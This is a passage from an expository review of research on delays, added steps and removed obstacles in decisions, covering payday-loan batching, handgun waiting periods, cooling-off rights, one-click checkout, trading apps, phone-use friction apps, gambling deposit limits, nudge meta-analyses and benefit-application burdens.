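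A simple comparison of fast and slow loans gives the opposite result. Each extra hour of waiting was associated with slightly less repayment, probably because applications with mistakes take longer to process. A lender that looked only at its averages would conclude that delay reduces repayment.

### What borrowers did with the extra hours

The wait changed how borrowers behaved rather than who borrowed. Burlando and colleagues can rule out the explanation that people with second thoughts cancelled and left a more reliable group of borrowers. Customers withdrew only 580 approved loans in the period, compared with nearly 16,000 that the lender paid out, and those who missed a batch were no more likely to withdraw. Delayed borrowers did not send the money straight back either, as their repayments pulled ahead only from about the 17th day.

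Burlando and colleagues think the longer wait mainly changed how people used the money. Someone who had wanted the loan for a bet might have decided against it by morning or had to explain it to a spouse. The effect was 10.8 points among married borrowers and 1.2 among everyone else, and among married borrowers it came from delays that ran into the next day. But the lender's records do not show what anyone bought or discussed at home. A cooled impulse would also look the same in the data as better planning, such as an evening spent working out how to repay.

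In the earlier draft, missing a batch before noon added 4.9 hours to the wait and raised repayment by 2.8 points, while missing one after noon added 12.2 hours and raised it by 7.0 points. Both work out at 0.57 points per hour, so a night's sleep may have had no effect beyond the added waiting time.

Present bias alone does not explain the result. In that model, a wait protects people who must commit to a purchase before it begins, but these borrowers had committed only to the loan. When the cash arrived, they could spend it on anything, and the temptation was just as immediate. A better explanation would be that the craving had passed or the opportunity had expired, for example because a match was already over.

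The explanation that opportunities expired during the wait is less comforting, because a delay that prevents a bet on tonight's match also prevents the purchase of medicine needed tonight. Some indirect evidence supports it. The delay reduced default by 14.2 points among borrowers with good credit scores and by 3.3 among the rest. People with good scores can often get cheaper credit elsewhere if they are willing to wait, so those who chose this lender were probably in a hurry. But they could also most easily have borrowed from another fast lender. Burlando and colleagues cannot rule out that some used a second loan to repay the first, in which case their debt rose even though default fell.

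The lender made more profit on delayed loans, and the delayed customers did not seem less willing to borrow again. However, customers did not expect the delay. If one lender announced a wait, customers might go to a faster rival, which could explain why lenders compete on speed even if slower loans are more profitable. Burlando and colleagues leave open whether borrowers were better off, though they note that even the delayed loans usually arrived within a day.

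### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make people wait several days between buying a handgun and receiving it, without changing who may own one. The waiting period is meant to outlast the often brief states of mind in which people harm themselves or others. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) cites research finding that periods of heightened suicidal thinking last a few hours on average.

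*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses difference-in-differences to study every change to handgun waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. It estimates that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. The homicide result held up in every version of the analysis, but the suicide result did not hold up when the model allowed each state to have its own long-term trend.

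States choose when to pass such laws, and other things may be changing at the same time. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that required a five-day wait from February 1994 until an instant background check replaced it in November 1998. The act imposed new waiting periods on 19 states that had not chosen them. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17%. Ludwig and Cook had evaluated the same law in 2000 without finding a clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues classify 16 states differently, because some states that Ludwig and Cook counted as newly affected already had a waiting period or had adopted instant checks instead.

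Later studies agree more about suicide than about homicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) used changes in whether a delay existed and how long it lasted. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) studied a six-month nationwide surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley. The most recent estimates are in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026).

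| Study | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 1970–2014 | Down 7–11% | Gun homicides down 17% |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act years | Down 6% | Gun homicides down 17% |
| Edwards and colleagues | Down 2–5% | No significant change |
| Koenig and Schindler | Not the subject | All homicides 3% lower |
| Donohue and colleagues | Down 3.3% | Not the subject |
| Arnold and Priestley | Down about 5% | Not the subject |
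| Hadah and colleagues, laws adopted | Down 12% | Not the subject |
| Hadah and colleagues, laws repealed | Up 4.5% | Not the subject |

A 17% fall in gun homicides seems too large, because a waiting period can prevent a killing only if the killer would otherwise have used a gun bought on impulse from a seller who obeys the law. Many killers use guns they have owned for years or obtained illegally.

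The most credible range for the fall in suicides is 2% to 5%. Donohue and colleagues estimated a 7% fall using the older method, which uses states that changed their laws early as a comparison for states that changed theirs later. The estimate shrank to 3.3% when they removed those comparisons, which suggests that earlier estimates may have been too high.

The 12% estimate has several problems. Hadah and colleagues report that gun suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000 people overall but by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people. White people are more than half of the population, so a fall that large among them would mean an overall fall of at least 7 per 100,000, unless gun suicides rose steeply among everyone else. A delay in buying a gun should also have little effect on suicides by other means, yet these fell among men, white people and people over 55 after states adopted waiting periods, and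 rose by 12.6% overall after states repealed them. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that other changes in the same states may explain part of their results.

Researchers also disagree about who benefits. Donohue and colleagues found the clearest effect among people aged 21 to 34, whose gun suicides fell by 6.1%, and weaker, statistically insignificant effects at older ages. Hadah and colleagues report a 40% fall among people over 55, which they say is not statistically significant. Donohue's results fit the idea that suicide is more often impulsive among young people.

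A waiting period would save few lives if people turned to other means. Luca and colleagues saw signs of a partial shift in some versions of their analysis, but Edwards and colleagues found no significant increase in suicides by other means, and neither did Donohue and colleagues. According to ICPSR, Arnold and Priestley estimate that suicides of all kinds fell by 2%. They found the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Goss and Mangrum found that bettors also cross state borders, and in both cases a longer drive made the restriction more effective.

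RAND, a research organisation that reviews gun studies, rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate" in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020). That rating seems about right for suicide but generous for homicide, where estimates range from no detectable effect to a 17% reduction.

These laws isolate the effect of waiting less cleanly than the Mexican batches do. Many states introduced background checks at the same time, and several of the studies count permit systems as waiting periods, although a permit also requires paperwork. A wait also delays people who want a gun quickly for protection. The homicide totals would include any who were killed because the wait left them defenceless, but none of these figures measures the fear and inconvenience of waiting.

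### The right to cancel afterwards

Under the cooling-off rule of the FTC, America's consumer protection agency, door-to-door sellers must tell customers who spend more than $25 that they can cancel within three business days. The rule is for people who buy under pressure from a salesperson and change their minds after the salesperson leaves.

Few customers use their right to cancel a purchase during a cooling-off period. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses whose customers have this right. Businesses that gave only a written notice overwhelmingly said that customers rarely or never cancelled, which is consistent with studies from the 1960s and 1980s. Customers who were also told orally were significantly more likely to cancel. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about cost said the right had cost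 them little or nothing.

Customers cancel more often when the seller tells them aloud that they can, and satisfied customers would have no reason to respond that way. Unless the sellers who mention the right differ in other ways, some of the customers who receive only a written notice probably want to cancel and don't. A low cancellation rate could still mean that most people are happy with what they bought, though sellers are not an ideal source on their customers' regrets.

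Present bias explains why. Cancelling is an investment good, like the benefit application that took 5 units of effort and brought 7 later. On the evening of the sale, with β = 0.6, cancelling tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (7 − 5) = 1.2, so the customer plans to do it. The next day the effort is immediate, so they put it off, and this repeats each day until the right to cancel expires.

Procrastination prevents a handgun sale that has a waiting period, because the buyer has to go back to the shop to collect the gun. It has the opposite effect under a cooling-off right, where the customer keeps the purchase unless they cancel it.

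The delay on the Mexican loans came before the money arrived, but it worked like a cooling-off right because the loan went through unless the customer contacted the lender to stop it. Hardly anyone did, so any benefit came from how people used the money afterwards. A wait that requires a second decision is therefore a stronger safeguard than one that ends with automatic delivery, though more people who still want the product will miss out because they forget to come back.

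### A ban on buying alcohol after ten

In March 2010, the German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped shops and petrol stations from selling alcohol between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Anyone who expected to want a drink at midnight could still buy it at nine for the same price, so the ban was only a minor nuisance for people who planned ahead.

In 2010, the German state of Baden-Württemberg banned shops from selling alcohol between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The economists Jan Marcus and Thomas Siedler compared hospital records there with those from other German states. They found that the ban reduced alcohol-related hospital stays among adolescents and young adults by about 7%. Some of the drinking that put young people in hospital had evidently depended on being able to buy more alcohol late at night.

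These drinkers may not have expected to want more alcohol, or they may have expected it and chosen not to keep any at home. The hospital records don't show which. Either way, the ban helped, and people who planned ahead could still drink late. Bernheim and Rangel's model supports this kind of restriction. Bars could still serve alcohol after ten, usually at higher prices, so the ban changed the price of a late drink as well as the wait for one.

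### Preventing an act or postponing it

Donohue and colleagues compared yearly suicide totals for up to five years after a law changed. If waiting periods only postponed suicides by a week, these totals would hardly change, because nearly all of the postponed deaths would fall in the same year. A lasting fall means that some people survived the crisis and did not die in a later one.

Koenig and Schindler found a similar effect on gun sales. During the surge that began in late 2012, sales rose less in states with a delay. The surge lasted six months and most waiting periods last a few days, so purchases that went through a few days late would still have been counted, and some buyers must have lost interest. In Mexico the loans were only postponed, but the rise in repayment lasted. Burlando and colleagues followed every loan for at least 164 days, and repayment among the delayed borrowers did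 not fall back to the level of the others.

How long a wait needs to be is much less certain. Handgun waiting periods have ranged from 2 to 15 days. If the most dangerous thoughts usually pass within hours, the first day or two should provide most of the protection, and a two-week wait would mainly inconvenience people who were never at risk. Hadah and colleagues found that each extra day was associated with fewer gun suicides, which suggests that longer waits do add protection, but their other estimates have problems that make this one hard to rely on too.

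The case for a wait beforehand is strongest when the result can't be reversed. A right to cancel lets a customer return a vacuum cleaner, but it can't undo a death, and it is little use once a bet has been settled or a loan spent. If a purchase is easy to return, a right to cancel protects customers who change their minds without delaying everyone else, provided that cancelling takes about as little effort as buying.

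The shortest of these delays lasted hours. App designers more often add pauses of a few seconds, which are too short for a crisis to pass or a spouse to come home. If those pauses work, they must work in some other way.

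## Experiments that add or remove a few steps

Saving a card number for one-click ordering spares a shopper perhaps a minute of typing. A step that small can prevent a purchase only by being a nuisance or interrupting something the shopper was doing without much thought.

### Buying with one click

In January 2017 a large Asian retailer that specialises in goods such as shoes and clothes began to let customers order on its website with one click. Murat Unal and Young-Hoon Park studied 35 months of its records for *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (2023). Over the 15 months after signing up for one-click ordering, 977 customers spent 28.5% more on average than before, ordered 43% more often and bought 36% more items (Lee, 2023, *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study*).

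These customers chose to sign up, and they had already been spending $14.98 a month when other customers spent $6.21, according to Unal and Park's (2021) working paper, also titled *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*. Unal and Park therefore estimated each customer's chance of signing up, using 72 variables built from past orders, returns, discounts, site visits, taste for variety, age, gender and region. They paired 801 of the 977 adopters with customers who had nearly the same estimated chance but did not sign up. The two groups bought at about the same rate in the year before sign-up, and the adopters bought more afterwards.

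In the working paper, Unal and Park estimated that spending rose 17.4% over 12 months and orders rose only 5.1%, far below the later estimate of 43%. Part of that gap may arise because they added 1 to each monthly figure before taking logarithms, which shrinks changes in small numbers. They did this because customers often bought nothing in a month. If someone goes from ordering in 10 months out of 100 to ordering in 14, orders rise by 40%, but the average logarithm rises by about 0.03, which would be interpreted as a 3% increase.

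Matching customers on past behaviour does not account for their plans. Unal and Park also compared early adopters with customers who signed up later in the year, and the result for the first three months was almost the same (28.4%, against 29.7% in the main analysis). This makes it unlikely that the effect arose only because people who like one-click shopping are a different sort of customer. But people may sign up just when they are about to buy a lot, for instance after starting a new job. The effect was largest at the start and smaller over the full year, which fits a burst of planned shopping as well as it fits a novelty wearing off. Unal and Park calculate that a hidden factor would have to raise the odds of signing up by about 80% to explain away their result, and plans to buy a lot might well do that.

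Even if one-click buying caused the whole increase, customers were not necessarily worse off. The increase was about $4 a month, on a base of $14.98. The money did not come out of purchases at the retailer's physical shops, but Unal and Park think it may have come from competitors with slower checkouts, in which case total spending may not have changed.

Returns are the closest thing to a measure of regret in these records. The number of items returned rose by 1.4% and the share of purchases returned by 0.8%, so Unal and Park see only limited evidence of impulse buying. However, a low return rate is weak evidence that customers were happy, because people can put off returning an item just as they put off using a cooling-off right.

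Unal and Park favour a different explanation, that easier ordering made the whole site more pleasant to use. Adopters visited 7% more often, according to Lee, and looked at more pages per visit. They used the one-click button for only about half of their later orders. If this explanation is right, removing a step at the end of a purchase also affects how often people look for something to buy, and counting abandoned carts would not measure that effect.

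### The same investor on two devices

People who buy shares by smartphone could already buy them by computer, so a trading app makes buying easier without giving them new access. *Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) uses records from two German banks that show which device each order came from. More than 18,000 clients used a smartphone at least once between 2010 and 2017. The study compares purchases that the same person made in the same month on different devices, so neither the person's character nor month-to-month changes in their circumstances can explain any difference between devices.

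Purchases by phone were 5.6 percentage points more likely to be lottery-type assets, which are cheap and volatile and offer a small chance of a very large gain. The average for phone users was 12%. Phone purchases were also much more likely to be individual securities rather than funds, and more likely to be assets that had recently done extremely well or extremely badly. The pattern did not fade as people got used to the app.

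The time of day explains some of this. When Kalda and colleagues also adjusted for the hour of the trade, the effect fell from 5.6 points to 2.1. For most kinds of purchase they studied, the phone's effect was much stronger after five in the afternoon, when the exchanges had closed and people were more likely to be tired or at dinner. It was weaker between eight and nine in the morning, when the exchanges were also closed, so the closure is probably not the reason. Kalda and colleagues think phones encourage quick, intuitive decisions, especially in the evening. They found similar effects on iPads, which rules out the small screen as the cause, and among mutual funds, which the apps did not promote in their lists of the day's winners and losers.

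But investors choose which device to pick up. Someone who hears a tip in a restaurant has only a phone to hand, and might otherwise have bought the same share at a desk the next morning. If people had merely moved their gambles to the phone, their other trades should have become tamer. One of the banks launched its app at different times for iPhones and Android phones, and Kalda and colleagues used the gap to look for such a change. They found none. The change to look for is small, though. Phone trades made up about 15% of these investors' trades, so moving the gambles would have lowered the lottery share elsewhere by only about

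0.15 × 5.6 = 0.8 percentage points

Over 12 months, the phone purchases returned 0.6 percentage points less, relative to the market, than the same investors' other purchases, or €24 less on a typical phone purchase of €4,000. They also carried more risk, so their Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was 0.14 lower, against an average of 0.39.

Other studies of trading apps disagree about the harm. Liu, Mithas and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Apps, Trading Behaviors, and Portfolio Performance*, followed 20,665 Chinese investors and found that adopting an app had no overall effect on performance. The app helped people by letting them trade when they would otherwise have been too busy, but it also made them chase trends a little more. Moderate users did better than very light or very heavy ones. *Smartphone Trading Technology, Investor Behavior, and Mutual Fund Performance*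 found that an investment adviser's app led customers to move money in and out of funds more often. The extra trading probably raised the funds' costs, and returns fell even for customers who never installed the app. So making it easier for one person to act on impulse can cost other people money, and an assistant that considers only its own user's interests would not take that into account.

### Six seconds before Instagram

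Some people choose friction even though it takes up their time. One sec is a phone app for people who open other apps more than they would like. The user picks which apps to slow down. When they tap one of those apps, one sec fills the screen with a breathing animation, which lasts six seconds unless they change the setting. It then shows how often they have been trying to open the app, with one button to continue and one to go back.

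David Grüning of Heidelberg University and colleagues followed 280 people who used one sec for six weeks. On average, people backed out of 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app. They also tried less often, making 37% fewer attempts by the end than in the first week. Combining the two gives a fall in openings of about 60% (1 − 0.63 × 0.64), close to the reported 57%. Participants also said they spent less time on the apps and were more satisfied with how they used them.

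The field study had no comparison group. Its baseline was the first week with one sec already running, and people tend to install such an app when their phone use bothers them most, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. The times people backed out are harder to dismiss, because each began with a tap on an app that would otherwise have opened. People could still have come back a minute later, but that should have increased the number of attempts, which went down.

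The researchers then tested one sec's features separately in a randomised online experiment in which 500 people could watch viral video clips. Giving people the option to decline the clip reduced viewing the most, and the delay reduced it somewhat. A message encouraging people to think about whether they wanted to watch had no effect.

It is odd that the decline button did best, because in the present-bias model an obstacle works by adding effort or delaying the pleasure, and this button does neither. It presents stopping and continuing as equal options. That would help someone who was acting out of habit and had not noticed there was a decision to make, but it would do much less for someone with a strong craving who already knows they could stop.

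An assistant that adds a line about the dangers of gambling before placing a bet is relying on the only one of the three features that had no effect. The experiment gives more support to an assistant that waits a few seconds and asks whether to place the bet or drop it, with both answers equally easy to give. This is only a hint, because a video clip is much less tempting than a bet and the message was general. "You have lost £200 this month" might work better than advice to think twice, since it tells people something they may not know.

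Friction can also lengthen the activity it is meant to curb. Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, had 30 students browse a feed of 30 posts. Half could scroll freely, while the others had to react to each post, or mark it as uninteresting, before they could see the next. The students who had to react took an average of 8.7 minutes to get through the feed, compared with 3.3 for the others. They also remembered the posts much better, which may be because they spent longer on them. Over half of them found the reactions frustrating, and only three of the 15 wanted more apps to work this way.

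### Whether a short pause keeps working

Six weeks is too short to tell whether people get used to a six-second pause. In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) collected the usage logs of 1,039 people who had already been using one sec for an average of 13.4 weeks. The logs contain 1.3 million attempts to open an app, over 80% of them for social media. People backed out of 33% of all attempts, close to the share in the six-week study.

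The number of attempts to open apps each day fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The share of attempts that people abandoned also fell. Haliburton and colleagues mostly see this as a good sign, because they think people stopped opening apps out of habit and the remaining attempts were deliberate. Several users described this change, but another said that after a couple of months they just sat through the wait to get to Instagram, and it no longer stopped them much.

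Both accounts predict a falling share, and the logs do not record people's intentions. The fall in attempts favours the first account, because a person who had merely got used to the pause would have no reason to tap less. But the researchers recruited only people who still had one sec on their phones, so the logs exclude anyone who had found it useless and deleted it. The data for later weeks come only from people who had kept the app for a long time. Its lasting effect on everyone who installs it is probably smaller than these curves suggest.

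Some people also seem to have switched the protection off. About 27% of users had at least one gap of two days or more in their logs, and the average gap lasted nine days. Gaps were most likely to begin on a Friday, and attempts to open the slowed apps rose in the hours before one. This looks like people removing the delay when they most wanted to use the apps, though a phone left unused for the weekend would leave the same gap. After a break, attempts started high and fell within a day or two. A restraint that people can remove at any time therefore still seems to help somewhat, provided they return to it.

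### Daily limits on screen time

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested a stronger restraint in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment with 1,933 American smartphone users. They gave some users software for capping their own time on each app. The caps applied from the next day, so people had to set them before they were tempted. Of those offered the software, 89% used it to set limits, though nobody paid them to. Over 12 weeks, the offer cut their time on social media and similar apps by about 16%, or 22 minutes a day.

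This demand is good evidence that people see some of their own scrolling as a mistake. The economists also paid a random group to use the apps less for a few weeks. Those people went on using them less after the payments stopped, which shows that using the apps makes people use them more later. Allcott and his colleagues fitted a model to both results to estimate how much people would use the apps without self-control problems. They concluded that these problems cause 31% of social media use.

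That is a rare estimate of p, the share of choices that are impulsive. The break-even calculation for removing a hassle depends on p. The estimate applies to time, not money, and comes from people who had volunteered for a study of screen time. It also relies on the model's explanation of why people set limits. If the estimate is right, people wanted more than two thirds of their use on reflection, even though many of them were trying to cut down.

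Time limits seem to change what people do more easily than how they feel about it. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* describes a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen prompt when users reach a time limit they set themselves. Participants spent less time on the apps that gave them the most trouble and reported fewer problems with their phone use in general. Their problems with social media use and their confidence in their own self-control did not improve significantly.

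### Deposit limits in gambling

A deposit limit caps how much a gambler can pay into an account in a day, week or month. It is the closest equivalent to a screen-time limit, but it has done much less well in trials.

*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports an experiment with an online gambling company in the Åland Islands, Finland. The company randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt to set a deposit limit when they registered, just before their first deposit or just after it, or to see no prompt. For 90 days, the researchers tracked 4,328 of these customers who mainly played slot games. Only 6.5% of those without a prompt set a limit, compared with 45% of those who saw one at registration. Yet the prompted customers did not lose significantly less money, even among the most active tenth.

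This null result concerns the prompt to set a limit, so the limits themselves may still reduce losses. Across the three prompted groups, about 35% of customers set a limit, 29 points more than in the unprompted group. Losses were roughly 10% lower in the prompted groups, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the difference were real and came entirely from the extra limit-setters, their losses would have fallen by nearly a third. The trial was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

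There are also good reasons the limits might have done little. Half of the customers gambled on three days or fewer, so most limits had nothing to restrain. Nearly a third of the people who set a limit at registration later raised or removed it. The change took seven days to take effect, but that delay doesn't protect someone who is still gambling a week later. Customers who hit a limit could also open an account with another company, where the researchers could not see their gambling.

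Comparing people who set limits with people who don't can make limits look either harmful or helpful. In the Finnish study's unprompted group, customers who set a limit and kept it lost more than those who set none, probably because heavy gamblers sought out the tool. Among people who saw the prompt at registration, those who set a limit and kept it lost less, probably because cautious people accepted the suggestion. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, found that Australian customers who set limits went on to bet and lose less than customers who did not. Given the Finnish results, this difference is weak evidence about the effect of limits.

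Most trials have struggled to get people to set a limit at all. In January 2026 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests ways of changing behaviour, published *Financial institutions as harm reducers*, which reports a trial with Danske Bank customers who had recently spent at least £150 on gambling in 30 days. The messages told customers about the bank's gambling blocks and spending limits, or asked them to guess how much they spent. Of the customers sent a message, 64% opened it, but about 1% set up a block or limit, roughly the same share as among customers who got no message.

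| Trial | People | Share who set a limit or block | Gambling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanova and colleagues | 4,328 new slot players | 6.5% unprompted; 22% to 45% prompted | No significant change in losses |
| Heirene and Gainsbury | About 25,000 betting customers | 0.08% without a message; 0.71% with one | Lower among those who chose to set a limit |
| Behavioural Insights Team | 9,701 bank customers | 1.0% without a message; 0.8% or 1.1% with one | Deposits 1.2% or 3.0% lower, not significant |

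(The uptake figures for the Australian trial come from a review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*.)

One of the Behavioural Insights Team's two messages led to slightly fewer blocks and limits than no message, so its results are not as consistently encouraging as it suggests. Its advice to let customers set blocks and limits in the app, without having to contact staff, is better supported. Betting on a phone takes seconds, so customers who have to call the bank to restrain their betting find it harder to stop than to bet. The Finnish prompt put the limit into a form that people were already filling in, and many more of them set one.

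Attempts to improve deposit limits can add to the friction of setting them. According to Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware study finds safer gambling tools backfire*, the Behavioural Insights Team tested new designs that reduced the number of customers who used deposit limits, perhaps because the designs made setting a limit more work. A gentler tool can also draw people away from a stricter one. In an online experiment with 6,049 British gamblers, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (2023) found a risk that people already suffering harm would choose a spending limit when they might otherwise have blocked gambling payments altogether.

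Many deposit limits are too high to restrain gamblers. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that only about one in five gambling accounts uses a deposit limit, and that more than a third of those limits exceed £50,000. Since 30 June 2026, the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, has required every online operator to offer a deposit limit, but customers can still decline it or choose a very high one.

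Since October 2024, online gamblers in the Netherlands have needed to make an effort to raise a limit rather than to set one. Everyone starts with a monthly limit of €350, or €150 if they are under 24. Players who want a higher limit have to ask, and the operator must then explain the dangers. The Dutch regulator says that large losses have become less common and that players have not left for illegal sites in significant numbers, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling regulator reports positive results from player loss limits*. These are the regulator's figures on its own policy, with no randomised comparison. Still, the policy avoids the problem that most of the trials ran into, because it does not rely on gamblers to foresee that they will need a limit.

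### How large such effects are on average

Nudges, or choice architecture, are changes to the way a choice is presented, such as a default, a reminder or an extra step. *The effectiveness of nudging*, by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is substantial for such cheap measures. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults and the effort each option takes, worked better than information or reminders.

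Small studies vary a lot by chance, so if journals mostly publish the ones that happen to find large effects, the published average will be too high. Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of this. Later that year, in a reply titled *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many weak results are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a range that included zero.

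That title claims more than the data support. The studies ranged from cafeteria layouts to pension forms, and an average near zero could still mean that some measures work well and many do nothing. Corrections of this kind are also less reliable when the true effects vary so much. But the reanalysis is a good reason to distrust any single small study with a striking result, including the ones on phone apps.

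*RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, covers all 126 trials that two large American nudge units had run, published or not, with 23 million people in total. In academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8% over the comparison group. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

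The 1.4-point effect is the best available guide to what a typical letter, email or reminder achieves, but it says little about the effect of a delay or a missing checkout step. DellaVigna and Linos left out defaults, and most of the trials encouraged people to do something useful, whereas the aim here is to stop them from doing something they will regret. The comparison is closer for warnings and invitations to set a limit. Without a message, 1.0% of Danske Bank's customers restricted their gambling, and an 8% improvement would raise that to 1.08%. A trial would need about a quarter of a million customers in each group to detect that difference reliably, and nearly 99% of the customers would still have no limit.

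## Evidence that removing obstacles helps people

The US government gives college grants to students from low-income families, but only if they fill in a form. In 2008 the form had more than a hundred questions, many about figures the parents had already reported on their tax return. Applying takes effort now and brings money later, so the same present bias that leads people to place a bet can lead them to put off the form.

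### Filling in the form

For *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (2012), Eric Bettinger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with the tax-preparation company H&R Block. When low-income families came in to have their taxes done, staff offered a random group help with the college aid form too. Software copied what it could from the tax return, and the tax preparer asked the remaining questions, which took about ten minutes. These families also got an estimate of their aid and the prices of nearby colleges. Another random group got the estimate and the prices but no help with the form.

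Among high school seniors whose families got help with the form, 36% completed two years of college within the next three years, compared with 28% of those whose families got neither help nor information. Information alone made no difference. Every group could claim the same grants, so the gain came from making the form easier to complete, and it was very large for ten minutes of work. The average letter or reminder in DellaVigna and Linos's trials changed behaviour by only 1.4 percentage points, but it left all the work to the recipient. The families in Bettinger's study also had someone helping them in person and their papers with them, so software that fills in the form at home might achieve less.

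Information also failed in a much larger trial. The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, tried to make it simpler for 785,000 low- and middle-income students to choose and apply to colleges, but their enrolment patterns did not change (Gurantz, 2020).

Information helps more when people don't already know it. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, studied 30,000 elderly people who were probably eligible for SNAP, the main American food benefit, but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who were told nothing enrolled, compared with 11% of those who were told they were likely to qualify and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. Even in that last group, most people did not enrol.

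### Whom the obstacles keep out

One argument for leaving applications tedious comes from the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, who proposed in 1982 that an ordeal, a burden with no value in itself, could steer benefits to the people who need them most. Suppose a benefit is worth £100 and claiming it means queueing for five hours. Someone who could earn £30 an hour would lose £150 by queueing, so they stay away. Someone who could earn £10 an hour would lose only £50, so they join the queue, and the agency reaches the poorer person without checking anyone's income.

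This works only if the ordeal is a heavier burden for the people it is meant to deter, a condition that *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) also states. *Who Is Screened Out* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that the same model can give the opposite result if the burden is mental effort. Suppose the queue is replaced with a difficult form that takes the higher earner two hours and the lower earner, who struggles with official language, 15. The form costs the higher earner £60 of time and the lower earner £150, so the higher earner claims and the lower earner gives up.

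Deshpande and Li tested the theory on closures of Social Security offices, where Americans can get help applying for disability benefits. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, or 3.3 per zip code per quarter. The number of people approved fell by 16%, or 2.6. If everyone missing from the approvals had stopped applying, the share of deterred applicants who would have qualified is

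2.6 ÷ 3.3 = 79%

The same figures imply that only about half of applicants normally qualified, so the closures mainly deterred people who were entitled to the money. Some of the drop in approvals may instead be due to people who applied without help and presented their case badly, but that would fit the theory no better. The effects were largest among people with little education and among those with moderately severe conditions. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer trip. This also fits the theory poorly, because a queue is the textbook example of a useful ordeal.

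The food-benefit experiment gave the opposite result. People who enrolled because of the information or the help received lower benefits and were less sick than those who enrolled without either. The obstacles had kept out people with less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. *Ordeal Mechanisms, Information, and the Cost-Effectiveness of Subsidies* (2018) also reports a trial in rural China in which making families go to some trouble for subsidised eyeglasses modestly improved targeting when there was no information campaign.

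The studies observed different people, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. An office closure takes help away from people who were relying on it, while a letter offering help reaches people who had never asked, and those who respond may be the ones who find it easiest. The most burdened could still be among the 82% who did not enrol. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo themselves think their results are consistent with needier people facing larger obstacles to making the right choice.

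A requirement that is a nuisance to some people can be impossible for others to meet. *Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) examines a rule that cut off SNAP after three months for childless adults under 50 unless they could show 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or training. The government suspended the rule during the recession that began in 2007, and it later returned county by county. The paper compares people aged 45 to 49 with exempt people aged 50 to 55, in counties with and without the rule. The rule reduced participation by 4.4 percentage points, or 7%, with no sign of an increase in employment. Participation fell by 6.5 points among people poor enough to receive the maximum benefit and by 2.2 points among the rest.

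The loss of poorer claimants does not by itself prove that a rule does harm. In the standard model, someone who drops out because claiming becomes slightly more of a hassle was already nearly indifferent to claiming, so they lose almost nothing. On that assumption, Cai and colleagues estimate that the rule cost claimants $1.27 for every dollar it saved the government, entirely through the added hassle for those who stayed. But many of those who left may have been unable to find enough work or to prove their hours. They would have lost the whole benefit, which averaged $192 a month for those on the maximum. Counting their losses raises the estimate to $2.19 per dollar saved. An assistant could help people prove their hours, but it couldn't find them 80 hours of work.

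### Saving by default

Automatic enrolment removes the application altogether. New employees join the company pension plan unless they opt out, so people who would never get round to filling in a form still save.

Automatic enrolment raises saving less than economists once thought. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) used nine natural experiments at American companies to follow employees over several years. According to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*, the estimated increase in saving fell from 2.2% of income to 0.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,100. Adding automatic increases in the savings rate brings the effect to only 0.8% of income.

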